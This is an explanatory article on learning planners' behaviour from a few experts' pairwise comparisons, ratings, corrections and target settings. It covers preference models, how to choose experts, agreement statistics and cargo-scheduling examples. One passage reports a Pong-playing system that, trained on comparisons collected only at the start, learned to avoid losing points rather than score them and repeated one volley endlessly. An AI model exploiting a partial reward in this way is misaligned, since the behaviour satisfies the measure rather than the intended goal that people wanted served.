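# Learning Planning Behaviour from the Preferences of a Few Human Experts

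## What it means to train a planner on expert preferences

A planner is a system that selects a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Its output may be a flight schedule, a course of radiation treatment or a list of steps that a language model writes. To train a planner on expert preferences, engineers show plans to experts, record which plans they judge better, and adjust the planner to produce more plans like those. The method is useful when nobody can specify in advance what makes a plan good rather than merely workable. However, in a specialised field, perhaps only one to a dozen people are both qualified and available to judge plans.

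### Valid plans and good plans

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates planning with a truck in Paris and a package that has to reach London. The planner receives the starting situation, the goal and the permitted actions. "Load the package, drive to London, unload" is a plan because those actions, taken in that order, lead from the starting situation to the goal.

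Some planners find such a sequence by search. *Nudging Automated Planners with Learned User Preferences* (Yaman, Eskridge and colleagues, 2024) describes one for cargo flights, the Global Mission Scheduler, which chooses where an aircraft refuels and its crew sleeps between pick-up and drop-off. It uses A*, an algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first. A route is more promising if it takes less total time, with a penalty for rest at any base outside a favoured group. The program then sets take-off and landing times around what each base has available.

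Trajectory optimisation suits continuous movement, such as that of a robot arm. The planner in *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) draws candidate action sequences at random and uses a learned model to predict where each would take the arm. It then scores the sequences and shifts the random draw towards those with high scores. The robot carries out only the first action, then the planner starts again from the new position.

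A language model can also plan, by reading the task and writing out the steps. Corrêa and colleagues gave several models 360 newly generated tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, while the best of three search-based planners solved 234. A language model's steps may break the task's rules, so a separate program checked every plan.

In that contest any valid plan counted as a success, but people who plan for a living want more than that. Yaman and colleagues write that the output of automated planners is "rarely adequate for the human planners". The software covers hard constraints, which no acceptable plan may break, but often ignores soft preferences, which are qualities that make a plan better but that a planner may trade against others. In their example, a scheduler found four workable plans for a cargo flight from Norfolk, Virginia, to Djibouti. An operator who puts punctuality first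 takes the plan that arrives on time with 43 flying hours. One who cares most about where the crew rests takes a plan that arrives two hours late, and one who wants to avoid an enlarged crew accepts a four-hour delay.

Some software lets the user state the priority directly. The airlift program ARTIV, for example, has settings for efficiency, speed and resilience (Breaking Defense, 2024). A priority can change the steps of a plan as well as its score. In the medication-delivery task in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025), a planner with a safety-first profile tended to approach the bed from the right where it could, even when the patient preferred the other side.

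### Why experts compare plans instead of specifying them

The obvious remedy is to write the preferences into the software as a reward function, which gives a number to each step of a plan. The plan's return is the sum of those numbers, often with later steps counting for less, and a plan with a higher return ranks as better.

Choosing the numbers in a reward function is harder than it looks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy driving task in which a safe trip earns 10, a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Suppose a driving system arrives safely on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Each of the three numbers seems sensible alone, but together they rank this system above leaving the car parked, and few drivers would agree with that ranking.

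A designer can also miss situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers tend to check a reward against the scenarios they have in mind, and that the same reward can produce unwanted behaviour in others, such as on a new type of terrain. The expert usually knows the task but not the mathematics, so an engineer has to translate. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 such engineers to choose between reward functions. When the engineers could see how closely each function's ranking of behaviours matched an expert's ranking, their rate of picking functions that led to good behaviour rose by 41%. The study was small and used one toy environment, but it suggests that even specialists have trouble judging from a formula whether it matches an expert's preferences. Users who struggle to formalise a preference may still recognise it in an example,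 which is why Seimetz, Eifler and Hoffmann (2021), in *Learning Temporal Plan Preferences from Examples*, asked users to mark example plans as good or bad.

Experts could instead demonstrate good plans, and software could infer a reward function from the demonstrations. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list several drawbacks: somebody must be able to give good demonstrations, the trained system struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. Comparisons can also teach behaviour that people cannot demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons of short video clips, in less than an hour. This worked because anyone could see which clip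 looked more like a backflip, even without knowing how the robot should move its joints.

This argument is weaker for scheduling than for robotics, because dispatchers make plans for a living and their old schedules can serve as demonstrations. Comparisons are then mainly useful for learning what a dispatcher would have preferred with more time or more options, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that demonstrations and comparisons can complement each other. However, a bare choice between two plans conveys at most one bit of information. Bıyık explains in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that because each comparison carries little information, a system may need many more rounds of comparisons than of demonstrations.

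### The training loop

Most of these systems go round the same loop:

1. The planner produces two or more plans for one problem.
2. An expert judges them. The simplest judgement is a pairwise comparison, which says which of two plans is better.
3. Engineers fit a preference model, an assumed rule that links how good the plans are to an expert to the answers the expert gives. The usual product of this step is a reward model, a learned function that scores plans.
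4. Engineers update the planner so that it favours plans with higher scores, and the loop starts again with new plans.

Some methods for language models, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs themselves.

Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, applied the loop to the landing paths of air taxis, for which no flight records existed. They fixed a large reward for landing, since they already knew the aircraft should land, and used the expert's answers to learn the penalties for jerk, acceleration and speed near the ground. Their program keeps a large set of possible weightings. For each question, it picks two different weightings, computes how an aircraft would fly under each, and shows the expert both groups of landings, which begin from the same starting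 points. The expert chooses the more realistic group, and the program then rates the weightings that fit this answer as more likely.

It matters that comparisons are collected repeatedly during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the beginning, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the system's early behaviour, and further training optimised the system for that part alone.

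### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit anything in step 3, engineers need a rule that turns the quality of two plans into a probable answer. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. Write U_A and U_B for how good plans A and B are to the expert. The probability that the expert prefers B is then

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_B − U_A))).

The probability that an expert prefers plan B depends only on the difference between the two plans' scores. It is 0.50 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when plan B scores 2 higher, and 0.98 when it scores 4 higher. Under this model, experts often choose the lower-scoring plan when the scores are close and rarely do so when they are far apart.

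An invented example makes this concrete. A dispatcher at a delivery company compares two plans for the same order. Plan A arrives 2 hours late and takes 41 flying hours; plan B arrives on time and takes 44. Suppose the dispatcher's preferences follow

U = −(1 × hours late + 0.5 × flying hours).

Plan A then has U = −22.5 and plan B has U = −22. Because plan B's U is higher by 0.5, the dispatcher prefers it with probability 0.62. If the dispatcher compared the same two plans on many separate days, they would still choose plan A about 38% of the time.

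Training runs this calculation in reverse, with the engineers inferring the weights from the dispatcher's answers. If the dispatcher picks plan B, which saves two hours of lateness for three extra hours in the air, that suggests an hour's delay counts for more than 1.5 flying hours. Plan C is on time but takes 46 flying hours. If the dispatcher prefers A to C, an hour's delay probably counts for less than 2.5 flying hours. If neither answer was a slip, an hour's delay is therefore equivalent to between 1.5 and 2.5 flying hours (under the formula above, it is exactly 2). Fitting software uses all the answers at once, looking for the weights that make them most probable.

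Comparisons cannot fully determine U, however many there are. For example, adding 100 to the U of every plan changes no answer. Doubling both weights keeps the plans in the same order but raises the probability for plan B from 0.62 to 0.73, so the overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the dispatcher answers. Nabail and colleagues therefore claim only to recover one of a family of reward functions that would yield the same preferences, not the expert's one true function.

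### What "little data" can mean

A team that reports training a planner on little data may mean few experts, few judgements or few planning problems. Six hundred judgements could come from one dispatcher who compared many plans for three orders, or from twelve dispatchers who each judged fifty pairs, together covering two hundred orders. Collecting more judgements on the same orders gives a more precise estimate of one dispatcher's weights, while adding orders tests whether those weights still hold when an airfield closes or the cargo is perishable. Finding out whether colleagues share the weights requires more dispatchers, and how much a larger pool helps depends on how much its members differ.

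Katz and colleagues needed about 40 answers, or some 15 minutes of an expert's time, to learn only three weights for one kind of landing. In their main experiments, a program answered in place of an expert, using a hidden reward function. They describe those results as optimistic because the program made no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, mostly from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. A full ranking of the four Djibouti plans would yield six pairwise comparisons, all from one person about one mission.

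### One operator's preferences or a profession's standard

A team also has to decide whose preferences the planner should learn. Yaman and colleagues set out to learn those of the operator who uses the scheduler. One expert is enough in principle for that purpose, and a colleague's dislike of the resulting plans does not show that anything went wrong. Katz and colleagues instead asked whether a landing looks realistic. That is not a matter of one pilot's taste, and a second expert could reasonably dispute the first one's answer.

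In the delivery example, suppose a second dispatcher counts each hour of lateness at 0.5 instead of 1. Plan A then scores 0.5 higher than plan B for this dispatcher, and the probability of preferring plan B falls to 0.38. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of answers from both dispatchers would rate the two plans about equally, although neither dispatcher does. If the model is meant to serve the first dispatcher, the second one's answers have made it worse. If it is meant to reflect the company's or the profession's standard, the tie may be correct, because there may be no settled standard for this pair.

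The choice also affects testing. Engineers should test a planner built for one operator by checking whether that operator likes its plans for new problems. If the planner is meant to represent a standard, they need judgements from at least one expert whose judgements they didn't use in training.

### History and present state

The approach grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, replacing the numbers with comparisons. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to large neural networks in 2017, with human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or some $36 at the US minimum wage. Senior flight planners'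 time costs more, and only a handful of them are available.

By 2025 much of the research concerned language models. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe reward models that learn from human judgements, from the judgements of other language models, or from both. These models score either a finished answer or each step towards it. Scoring each step is appealing for plans, but they warn that labels for each step are expensive to collect and that the right score for an intermediate step is hard to define.

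Robotics researchers are still trying to learn more from each comparison. Nabail and colleagues reported in 2026 that their planner learned simulated manipulation tasks from less experience, on average, than the earlier methods they compared it with. The planner deliberately tries actions whose consequences or value it cannot yet predict well. The answers in their experiments came from the simulator's own reward function, so the gains were shown only with error-free answers. A working dispatcher, who sometimes makes mistakes, would probably have to answer more questions.

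## Choosing the experts and dividing their time

Which experts a team needs to recruit depends on whose preferences the planner should reflect. If the planner will serve one dispatcher, that dispatcher is the only expert needed. If it should suit every dispatcher at an airline, or the whole profession, the experts are a sample, and the team has to consider how to select them as well as how many to recruit.

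### Whom to recruit

Most teams recruit experts they can easily reach, often colleagues from one hospital, unit or school. These colleagues tend to have had the same teachers and follow the same written protocol, so a local habit can be mistaken for a rule of the profession.

Even experts at the same workplace can prefer different plans. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, two physicians compared ten pairs of prostate radiotherapy plans without knowing how each plan was made. The physician who had produced one plan in each pair preferred the clinic's usual plan in six cases and their own in two. The other physician, who had no part in the planning, preferred the clinic's plan in three cases and the colleague's in five. With only ten cases, this difference could be due to chance, but a team that consulted just one of the physicians would have trained its planner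 on an overall preference opposite to the other's.

Drawing names at random from a list of everyone who qualifies is better than asking for volunteers, who are easier to find but more likely to have spare time or strong opinions about automation. If a random draw is impractical, the team can at least choose people from different sites, with different training and years of service.

A single expert can also be enough for a planner that many people will use, if the organisation has authorised that expert to approve plans for everyone. Otherwise, the team cannot tell the expert's personal habits from shared standards, however many hours the expert gives.

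### Why more people help more than more hours

Recall the delivery company, where one dispatcher counted an hour of lateness at 1 and another at 0.5. Suppose a team wants to know μ, the average weight across the whole profession. Dispatcher i has a personal weight of μ + b_i, where b_i is a lasting departure from the average. Each judgement gives a noisy reading of that personal weight, μ + b_i + e_ij, where e_ij is the error in judgement j. (A pairwise comparison gives a cruder reading than a number would, but the same reasoning applies.)

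The team averages n readings from each of k dispatchers. Its estimate misses μ by the average of the k departures plus the average of the kn errors. Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by how many there are, and the variances of independent errors add up. Therefore

variance = between-expert variance / k + within-expert variance / (kn).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the miss. If the standard deviation is 0.3 between experts and 1 within an expert, the formula gives:

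| Experts | Judgements each | Total judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 25 | 300 | 0.10 |

With three experts, the between-expert part of the variance is 0.3² / 3 = 0.03. Extra judgements from the same experts reduce only the within-expert part, which is already 0.003 after 100 judgements each, so collecting ten times as many lowers the standard error by about 0.01. Spreading the original 300 judgements over twelve people cuts the between-expert part to 0.0075.

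If the planner serves one dispatcher, b_i is part of what the team wants to learn, so only the within-expert part remains. The standard error then falls from 0.10 after 100 judgements to 0.03 after 1,000. The standard error is also smaller for a small, closed group. If the company employs four dispatchers and wants a planner for those four, three participants leave one person unobserved. The between-expert part is multiplied by 1 − 3/4, and the standard error is 0.10, the same as with twelve dispatchers drawn from a large profession.

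### When the experts are not a random sample

The formula assumes that the team draws each expert independently from the group it cares about, which isn't true of colleagues from one hospital. Suppose hospitals differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the total standard deviation between experts is still 0.3. The standard error for the profession's average is then 0.22 with twelve experts from one hospital making 25 judgements each, and 0.18 with three experts from three different hospitals making 100 each. The larger group has the larger error because all twelve experts share their hospital's deviation from the average.

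Selection can also bias the whole group of experts in the same direction. If volunteers give lateness a weight 0.2 higher than their profession does, the estimate will settle 0.2 too high. Adding volunteers shrinks the calculated standard error without correcting the estimate, so the team becomes more confident in a wrong value.

### Measuring agreement

To find out how much the experts differ, the team needs several of them to judge the same plans. The raw share of matching answers is hard to interpret, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

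κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two experts agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two dispatchers compare 30 pairs of plans and agree on 24. If the software shuffles which plan appears on the left, they would agree on about half by chance, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

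Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between answers about the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between answers picked at random from the whole set. For the two dispatchers, alpha is 0.61 if left and right were chosen equally often. Alpha suits a small pool of experts with gaps in their schedule, because it works with any number of experts and with missing answers. It can also treat scores of 6 and 7 as closer than scores of 1 and 7. Plain kappa compares two experts at a time and counts every mismatch equally, though a weighted version counts near misses as partial agreement.

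Both coefficients are very uncertain in small studies. The standard error of kappa is approximately √(p_o(1 − p_o)/N) / (1 − p_e), where N is the number of items. For the dispatchers it is 0.15, which gives a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.89, or from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

This interval accounts only for chance in which plans the dispatchers saw, not for the choice of dispatchers. Another two might have agreed more or less. Adding a third helps little. If three experts' personal weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the standard deviation across the profession runs from about 0.16 to 1.9, even if the team knows each weight exactly and the weights follow a bell curve.

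### How far specialists agree about plans

The best evidence on real plans comes from a radiotherapy department in Italy. For *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment Among Radiation Oncologists*, Cagni, Botti and colleagues (2021) recruited all nine specialists who worked on head and neck cancer there. Five were radiation oncologists, the doctors who approve treatment plans, and four were medical physicists, who prepare them. Each specialist scored the same 65 plans from 1 to 7 without knowing how they were made.

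Pairs of specialists gave the same score to a median of 28% of plans, compared with 14% for random scoring. They agreed on whether a plan was acceptable for 78.5% of plans. For 15 of the 65 plans, at least one specialist found the plan unacceptable while another would have delivered it without further work. Oncologists agreed with physicists about as often as with one another.

Much of the 78.5% agreement could arise by chance. The median specialist rejected about 19% of plans. Two people who each rejected that share at random would agree on 69% of plans, because both would accept most of them. The observed agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.3. Cagni and colleagues compared their figure with a chance rate of 50% and did not calculate kappa for acceptability, because there were too few rejections.

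For the seven-point scores, kappa had a median of 0.46 across the 36 pairs of specialists and ranged from 0.12 to 0.68. (These must be weighted kappas, since plain kappa never exceeds the agreement rate.) A study with two of these specialists could have reported slight or substantial agreement, depending on the pair. Studies with two raters are common. Both *Updating approach for lexicographic optimization-based planning to improve cervical cancer plan quality* and *Template-based automation of treatment planning in advanced radiotherapy* used two oncologists and calculated kappa between them.

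Some of the disagreement came from experts' inconsistency rather than differences in preference. One oncologist and one physicist scored all 65 plans again at least a month later. They repeated their own scores on 40% and 52% of plans, and their acceptability verdicts on 86% and 97%. Two experts with identical preferences would agree only about as often as each repeats their own answers, so agreement between experts should be compared with self-agreement rather than with 100%. Without repeat scoring, a team would mistake this inconsistency for differences between experts.

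Agreement also depends on what the experts are asked. In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, oncologists rated separate features of head and neck plans. The intraclass correlation, another agreement measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.83 for the maximum dose to the spinal cord but 0.61 for how tightly the dose fitted one of the target areas.

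Experts who prefer one option equally often can also differ in how they judge the remaining cases. In *Automated radiotherapy planning for volumetric modulated arc therapy in lung cancer*, four physicians compared automatic with manual plans for 15 cases. Two of them each preferred the automatic plan nine times, but one preferred the manual plan in five of the other six cases, while the second preferred it in only one and called the rest equivalent.

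### The same plans for everyone, or different ones

Having all the experts judge the same plans lets the team measure their agreement, but it covers fewer problems in the same hours. Suppose the cost of lateness also varies from order to order, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If three dispatchers each judge the same 100 orders, the standard error is 0.19. If they split 300 different orders, it is 0.18. The difference is small because most of the error comes from having so few dispatchers. Using the same orders is a greater disadvantage when the planner has to learn many weights, such as how lateness matters for perishable cargo or when an airfield closes, since some of those situations may never come up in 100 orders.

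Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied this choice with about as many experts as planning teams have. Six or seven professional translators per language pair marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, and three of them rated each document. The researchers simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, then checked how often significant differences between translation systems in one study were repeated in another.

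For a fixed number of ratings, the rankings were most stable when one translator rated each item, all translators had equal workloads, and the same translator rated every translation of a document. This last condition prevents a lenient translator from raising the scores of whichever system they rate most. However, every simulated study drew on the same translators, so the results show how to use a given pool well but don't establish whether it represents other translators.

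Studies with crowds give more varied advice. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated two models, one of which matched human ratings better, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that reliably distinguished them. When they scored the models against the majority answer, one or two raters per item worked best in four of five datasets. When they scored how well a model matched the full spread of opinion, the best designs used 40 to 240 raters per item, with no more than 1,000 ratings in all. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that teams often need more than ten raters per item. A team with three experts cannot follow that advice, but it matters mainly to teams that want to reproduce the range of opinion in a profession.

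The choice of measure also explains a similar split in the results of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024). Counting which model wins on each item favoured more items, because a small change in an item's average rating seldom changes the winner. Measuring the average error size favoured more raters, and required at least 25 per item with 1,000 items. Pairwise comparisons of plans are closer to counting wins. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also found one or two raters per item best at most budgets in another crowd task, matching images to descriptions of parts of a neural network.

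These simulations of rating budgets treated every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead tracked who gave each rating. For a set of social media comments that the same raters had labelled in batches of 20, this raised the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart on majority-vote accuracy from 500 to 2,500. More ratings were needed because, as in the variance formula, one person's answers share that person's leanings and so carry less information than the same number of answers from different people.

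One result seems to favour small pools. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for simulated robots on a fixed number of comparisons from 10, 25, 50 or 100 crowd workers. With a standard single reward model, the robots behaved worse as the pool grew, because the model averaged conflicting answers. But the robots were scored on the task's built-in reward, not on whether people in general liked their behaviour. The answers from ten workers were more uniform, but not necessarily more representative.

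A team that needs a dependable score for each plan, rather than weights that hold across plans, can use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how reliable the average of its raters' scores will be. For k raters, the reliability is kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two single raters. *PainterBench* (2026) uses the formula to design its ratings of drawings, starting from a correlation of 0.39 for creativity. With that correlation, three raters reach a reliability of 0.66, and it takes five to pass 0.75.

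### A schedule for three experts with four hours each

Suppose the delivery company can have three dispatchers for four hours each, and that one comparison takes two minutes. Two minutes is a guess that a practice round should check. Katz and colleagues' expert needed less than half a minute per answer for simple landing paths, but a dispatcher who has to read two full schedules may need five minutes. Cagni and colleagues cut the number of plans per patient from five to three partway through their study because the workload was too heavy.

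| Part | Judgements per dispatcher | Minutes | What the dispatchers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing, practice and breaks | – | 40 | The same practice pairs |
| Shared items | 25 | 50 | The same pairs for all three |
| Repeated items | 10 | 20 | Ten of the shared pairs again, with left and right swapped |
| New items | 40 | 80 | Different pairs for each dispatcher |
| Reserve for testing | 25 | 50 | Plans for new orders, after training |

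The dispatchers judge the shared items in the first session, along with some of the new ones. The 25 shared items are too few to estimate kappa precisely. If two dispatchers agree on 20 of them, the 95% interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The team can still use these items to spot a dispatcher who regularly disagrees with the others, and investigate why before pooling the answers.

The team should put the repeated items in a second session, ideally some weeks later, so that the dispatchers don't remember their answers. The repeats should be scattered among the new items, much as *Clinical validation of a graphical method for radiation therapy plan quality assessment* mixed control cases at random among the plans that three oncologists judged. Thirty repeats, pooled over the three dispatchers, give a usable estimate of self-agreement. The 120 new items bring the number of different pairs available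 for training to 145.

The reserved expert time can't be used until the planner is trained, because the plans to be tested don't exist before then. It allows for 75 judgements, which will probably reveal only a large improvement. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for a related problem, deciding whether a language model can stand in for human annotators. Because the same three experts also supplied the training data, a planner meant for the wider profession should also be tested with an expert who didn't contribute to that data.

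With the earlier standard deviations, 75 training judgements from each of the three dispatchers give a standard error of 0.19 for the profession's average weight. Four more hours of comparisons, divided among the same three dispatchers, would lower the error to 0.18. Using those hours for a fourth dispatcher, on the same schedule as the others, would lower it to 0.16.

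## Choosing what kind of judgement to ask for

In the schedule for the three dispatchers, every judgement was a pairwise comparison. But a dispatcher who has spent two minutes reading two flight plans could also say how much better one is, grade each out of five, or repair the worse one. These answers can give more information than a simple choice, but they usually take more effort and allow mistakes that a simple choice does not.

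### Comparisons and rankings

Comparing two plans takes an expert little effort because it requires neither a scale nor an explanation. In the experiment reported in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), people judged the same items with comparisons, star ratings and numbers on a scale of their own, then picked the resulting ranking that best matched their tastes. They picked the ranking from comparisons most often, although they also tended to favour whichever method they had used last. Comparisons took the most time overall because the experiment covered every possible pair. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n items, so ten plans would need 45 comparisons.

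*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person comparing two poor options can only say which is less poor. It adds that people compare similar options more slowly and less accurately. An "about equal" button spares the expert an arbitrary choice, but it still doesn't show whether both plans are good or both are bad.

People tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option, so the time an expert takes may show how strong the preference is. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this pattern to learn more from each choice without extra work for the person. The method would probably work less well for flight plans, where an expert may be slow only because the schedule is long.

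Ranking several plans at once makes better use of experts' reading time than comparing two. Four plans can go in 24 orders, so ranking them gives at most log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits of information, while comparing two gives at most 1 bit. If each plan takes a minute to read, that is up to 1.15 bits a minute for the ranking and 0.5 for the comparison. The real gain is smaller, because experts may know which plans are best and worst but order the middle ones almost at random. The pairs within a ranking are also not independent, because a dispatcher who misreads one of four plans can get three of the six pairs wrong.

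### Ratings and sliders

A rating grades one plan, so it can show that every plan on offer is unacceptable. Participants in White and colleagues' study found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing. The best number of grades is less clear. In their simulations, five or six grades worked better than comparisons for one walking robot, but for a four-legged robot, two or three grades worked better than comparisons and adding more made the results worse.

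The main difficulty with ratings is that experts use the scale differently. White and colleagues handle this by fitting the boundaries between grades to each person. Their software sorts the rated examples by predicted quality, then places the boundaries so that each grade contains as many examples as the person put there. If a strict dispatcher calls 10 of 50 plans good and a lenient one calls 30 good, separate boundaries would allow for the difference. However, the strict dispatcher may have seen worse plans. Comparing the two dispatchers' ratings of the shared items can show whether the difference comes from strictness or from the plans.

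People can also lose track of their own scale. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, free numerical scores took the longest per question, and many participants struggled to remember their earlier scores. A few grades with written meanings, such as "unusable", "needs changes" and "ready to fly", should be easier to apply consistently.

A slider between two plans lets an expert show which one they prefer and how strongly. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) tested this in two experiments, with 18 and 14 people. Models that learned from slider positions predicted new answers from the same people better than models that learned from simpler choices. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also cites earlier work in which graded comparisons outperformed strict either-or ones. Each expert still decides what "much better" means, so with several experts, sliders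 need shared items just as ratings do.

### Corrections and takeovers

An expert can also change a plan instead of judging it. Suppose a dispatcher moves a refuelling stop, which cuts the delay by an hour but adds an hour of flying. The dispatcher presumably prefers the edited plan, which suggests that an hour's delay matters more to them than an hour in the air. A correction also shows what bothered the expert, which a choice between two ready-made plans may not.

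Corrections take more skill and time than choices, and they can mislead. The dispatcher may have moved the stop because of the crew's hotel, in which case the change in lateness was a side effect. The dispatcher may also have accepted the first workable repair, in which case the edited plan is better than the original but not necessarily the best available.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for preferring comparisons to corrections and demonstrations. A comparison can involve any two courses of action, whereas a correction only ranks courses that begin from the same situation, so comparisons can rule out more reward functions. The result covers what each form could teach with unlimited answers, and doesn't establish which teaches more when an expert gives only fifty. The advantage over corrections also depends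 on comparing plans for different problems, so a team loses it by only showing dispatchers two plans for the same order.

When a planner acts step by step, the expert can take over mid-run. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) turns such takeovers into comparisons. In the main experiments, a person supervises a simulated car in heavy traffic. The screen shows where the car will go over the next second, or ten time steps, if it continues with its current action. If that path leads to trouble, the person takes the controls.

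At each step of a takeover, the program records the person's action, a_h, and the action the car would have chosen, a_n. It assumes that a_h is better than a_n at the car's current position and at each of the next L positions on the forecast path. With L = 4, one step therefore produces five preference pairs. For each pair at a position s, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β log π(a_h | s) − β log π(a_n | s)).

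Here π(a | s) is the probability that the car chooses action a at position s, β is a fixed scale, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with β log π in place of U, so training makes the person's action more likely relative to the car's. A second loss, −log π(a_h | s), trains the car to imitate the person at positions where the person drove.

Copying the correction forward saves the expert from repeating it, but the copies become less reliable the further ahead they go. For example, steering left may be correct just before a parked truck but wrong once the car has passed it. In the driving task, success was highest at L = 4 and fell when L was much larger.

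Cai and colleagues tested the method with neural networks acting as the expert, and also with five university students who had driving licences and video-gaming experience. After 10,000 time steps of training with the students, 2,900 of them under human control, the car completed 76% of its test drives without help, compared with 46% for the best competing method. One training run took about 12 minutes.

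In the remaining experiments, every "expert" was a neural network. With these experts, the method succeeded in 80% of test drives, 80% of attempts to wipe a table with a robot arm and 51% of attempts to place a ring over a peg. The best competing methods reached 56%, 58% and 35%. The preference pairs were important to the driving result. In a separate test with a neural expert, success fell from 81% to 42% when the car learned by imitation alone.

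These experiments measured whether the car arrived safely, not whether the students liked how it drove, so they provide little evidence about soft preferences. The 2,900 steps also leave out the time the students spent watching without intervening. Cai and colleagues assume that every correction is the best possible one, and they ran all their tests in simulation. A dispatcher reviews a cargo schedule before the flight, so editing the finished plan is a more natural way to correct it than a takeover.

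### Targets and limits on outcomes

Experts who work with measurable outcomes often already think in targets and limits. In brachytherapy, which treats a tumour with a radioactive source inside the body, a clinician may aim to cover more than 95% of the tumour but accept 90%. The clinician may also aim for a bladder dose below 513 centigrays but refuse anything above 601.

In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) developed Active-MoSH to learn from such numbers. The expert first enters a soft target and a hard limit for each outcome. The system then shows a few plans, none of which could improve on one outcome without getting worse on another. The expert moves one target or limit, and the system updates its estimates and shows new plans.

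The system scores each outcome as 0 at its limit and 1 at its target. Past the target, improvements count a quarter as much, and eventually they stop counting. The system rules out any plan with an outcome that breaks its limit. The weights, λ, represent how much each outcome matters. The plan's overall score, s, depends mainly on its largest weighted shortfall, so excellent tumour coverage cannot easily make up for a very high bladder dose.

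Each move provides two kinds of information. The new number is a noisy reading of the target or limit the expert really has in mind. If α is that true value and a₁ to a_m are the numbers the expert has entered, then

p(α | a₁, …, a_m) ∝ p(α) × N(a₁; α, Σ) × … × N(a_m; α, Σ),

where N is a bell curve and Σ is its variance. If the system's estimate of the coverage target is 95%, the expert enters 93%, and both values are equally uncertain, the new estimate is 94%.

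The system also converts the move into a ranking of the displayed plans. If the expert changes a target, the system ranks the plans by how close they are to the new value. If the expert tightens a limit, plans that just satisfy it come first. If the expert relaxes a limit, the system favours plans in the newly allowed range that are near the new limit. If the expert changes nothing, the system increases its confidence in its current estimates of the bounds.

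The ranking then updates the weights:

p(λ | rankings) ∝ p(λ) × L₁ × … × L_m.

L is the probability of one ranking under the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best plan from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. For k plans in ranked order,

L = product over j = 1 to k of exp(s_j) / (exp(s_j) + … + exp(s_k)).

With two plans, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For example, three plans might have flights arriving 0, 1 and 3 hours late. If a dispatcher moves the lateness target to 1 hour, the system ranks the 1-hour plan first, the on-time plan second and the 3-hour plan last. This ranking has a probability of 32% under weights that score the plans 1, 0.5 and 0 in ranked order, but only 7% under weights that score them 0, 0.5 and 1. The dispatcher's move increases the odds of the first set of weights over the second by a factor of about 4.5.

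Converting moves into rankings can introduce errors. A dispatcher might relax the lateness limit to see what else is possible, and the system would treat this as a preference for later flights. Separate "explore" and "set" buttons could prevent this. The hard limits are also only estimates, so the planner should separately enforce any rule that must not be broken, such as a legal maximum on crew hours.

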